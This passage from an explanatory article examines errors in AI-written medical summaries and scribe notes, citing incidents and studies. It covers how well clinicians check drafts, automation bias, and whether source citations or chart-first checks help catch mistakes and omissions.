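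They found a summary labelled as the work of Annie, a tool made by Anima Health. It had appeared around the time he went to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but it didn't mention tonsillitis. It said he had chest pain and breathlessness, probably from heart disease, and that he had type 2 diabetes. It also listed his supposed medications, with doses. The address on the document was "Health Hospital" on "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

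The incident is fairly well documented. *Fortune*, which published Nolan's article, reviewed the records, and Matthew Noble, a doctor representing the National Health Service (NHS), acknowledged the mistake. Anima didn't respond to *Fortune*'s questions, so it isn't clear how the text arose. The address looks like a placeholder, so the tool may have picked up a sample document. It seems very likely, though not certain, that the summary triggered the invitation.

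Noble called it a one-off human error. He said the staff member checking the summary had spotted the problem and started correcting it, but got distracted and saved the original version. Requiring staff to confirm each new diagnosis before saving might have prevented the mistake. But it would also add clicks to every correct summary, and people who click through dozens of confirmations a day may stop reading them.

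Patients have caught other errors. Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, received 44 stories for its *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), several about mistakes that professionals had missed. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes an AI scribe that dropped "null" from the test result "null demyelination", which means no sign of a type of nerve damage that occurs in multiple sclerosis. The patient was left with an alarming false finding. Another note told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

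The stories came from people who chose to send them in, and one of them said that a recent clinic letter was more accurate than earlier ones. Healthwatch says it is unclear whether scribes introduce more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians do when they write their own notes. Patients can't be relied on to catch errors, because many never read their records or wouldn't recognise a wrong drug name.

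### How carefully clinicians check

An error stays in the record unless a clinician checks the passage that contains it, recognises the error, and saves the correction. If the probabilities of these three steps are $v$, $d$ and $s$, each given that the previous step succeeded, the share of errors left is

$$1-vds.$$

*Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of clinicians who use generative AI for documentation, found an average verification rate of 70%. If errors are spread evenly through the text, clinicians would check 70% of them ($v=0.7$). If they recognise 80% of the errors they check and save 99% of their corrections, about 45% of errors would remain. But experienced users may know which passages to distrust. If their checks covered 95% of the errors, about 25% would remain.

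The survey didn't establish whether clinicians were checking selectively or being careless. Clinicians who trusted the tools more checked less thoroughly, while those who had seen errors checked more. This suggests that as models improve and clinicians see fewer errors, they may become less likely to catch the ones that remain.

Misplaced trust in AI can make radiologists much less accurate, according to an experiment described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested mammogram ratings that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. Checking a summary may be easier than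 judging an ambiguous image because the chart often contains a clear answer, but the doctor still has to look for it.

The closest evidence for summaries comes from the NYU Langone editing study by Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*. The trainee doctors had ten minutes to read a patient's record and three minutes to edit each draft. Even after this editing, senior doctors judged the physician's version freer of confabulations in 26% of 200 comparisons and the model's in 9.5%, and saw no difference in the rest. Most of the differences were slight, and the models were 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Still, a brief review didn't make the models' drafts as free of confabulations as the physicians'.

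Subramanian and Rosner (2025), in *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, point out that the trainees were reviewing patients they didn't know, which may have made subtle errors harder to detect. A doctor who has looked after a patient all week should be better at spotting them. But April Liang, one of the Stanford researchers, found the drafts especially helpful for complex patients she had met shortly before discharge. One draft drew her attention to an anaemia she might not otherwise have passed on to the patient's primary care team. Drafts may therefore help most when the doctor doesn't know the patient well enough to check them from memory.

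### Links to the source notes

Summaries are easier to check when each statement cites the note it is based on. Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, tested such summaries, written by GPT-4o, with eight doctors. The doctors answered 19 questions about each of eight patients with heart failure, using the full record alone for half of the patients and the record plus a summary for the others.

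Access to the summaries made no clear difference to accuracy, which was 86.7% with them and 88.1% without. The time per patient was also similar, at 9.5 minutes with summaries and 10.3 without. The doctors said they valued the summaries' references to the notes, but when they had a summary, they answered 69.5% of the questions from it alone, without opening the record to verify the answer.

The design may have discouraged doctors from checking the references, which were at the bottom of the summary and weren't clickable. A doctor had to scroll down and then find the right note in the record. One suggestion was to show the source when the reader hovers over a statement. Every summary in the study had references, and the study didn't test whether doctors could detect planted errors, so it can't show whether references improve checking.

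The doctors did trust the summary more on some topics than on others. They relied on it alone for 82.7% of questions about past heart procedures, but for only 27.6% of questions about reasons to avoid ACE inhibitors, a common type of heart drug. Verma's group suggest that confirming something that appears in a summary is easier than trusting that an item missing from the summary is also missing from the record. That caution is reasonable, because summaries often omit things.

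Citations can't show readers what a summary has left out. MedAgentBrief linked every statement to its source, and the Stanford doctors reported no citation errors, but a quarter of the drafts they commented on were still missing information.

A reference may also support a misleading statement. If Parikh's tool had linked "disease progression" to the test result, he could have seen how small the rise was, but a less specialised reader might have seen a raised result and accepted the statement. If an earlier AI-written note contains an unconfirmed diagnosis, a link for that diagnosis will lead to a real note in the chart.

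Links that open the exact source passage should make wrong doses and invented appointments easier to catch. NYU Langone and Epic added citations to their tool after the editing study, but the published results come from the version without them. Researchers could test the links directly by planting errors in summaries and randomly giving doctors versions with or without links. If links raised the share of errors doctors caught from 60% to 75%, researchers would need about 150 planted errors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, and more if each doctor reviewed several.

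Omissions need a check that starts from the chart instead of the summary. Grolleau and colleagues propose that the doctor list a few essential facts about the patient and a panel of models check whether the draft includes them. In their tests, the panel agreed with the majority of seven physicians at least about as well as a single physician did. This check could catch a missing penicillin allergy if the doctor already knew about it, but a doctor who met the patient that morning might not have listed it.
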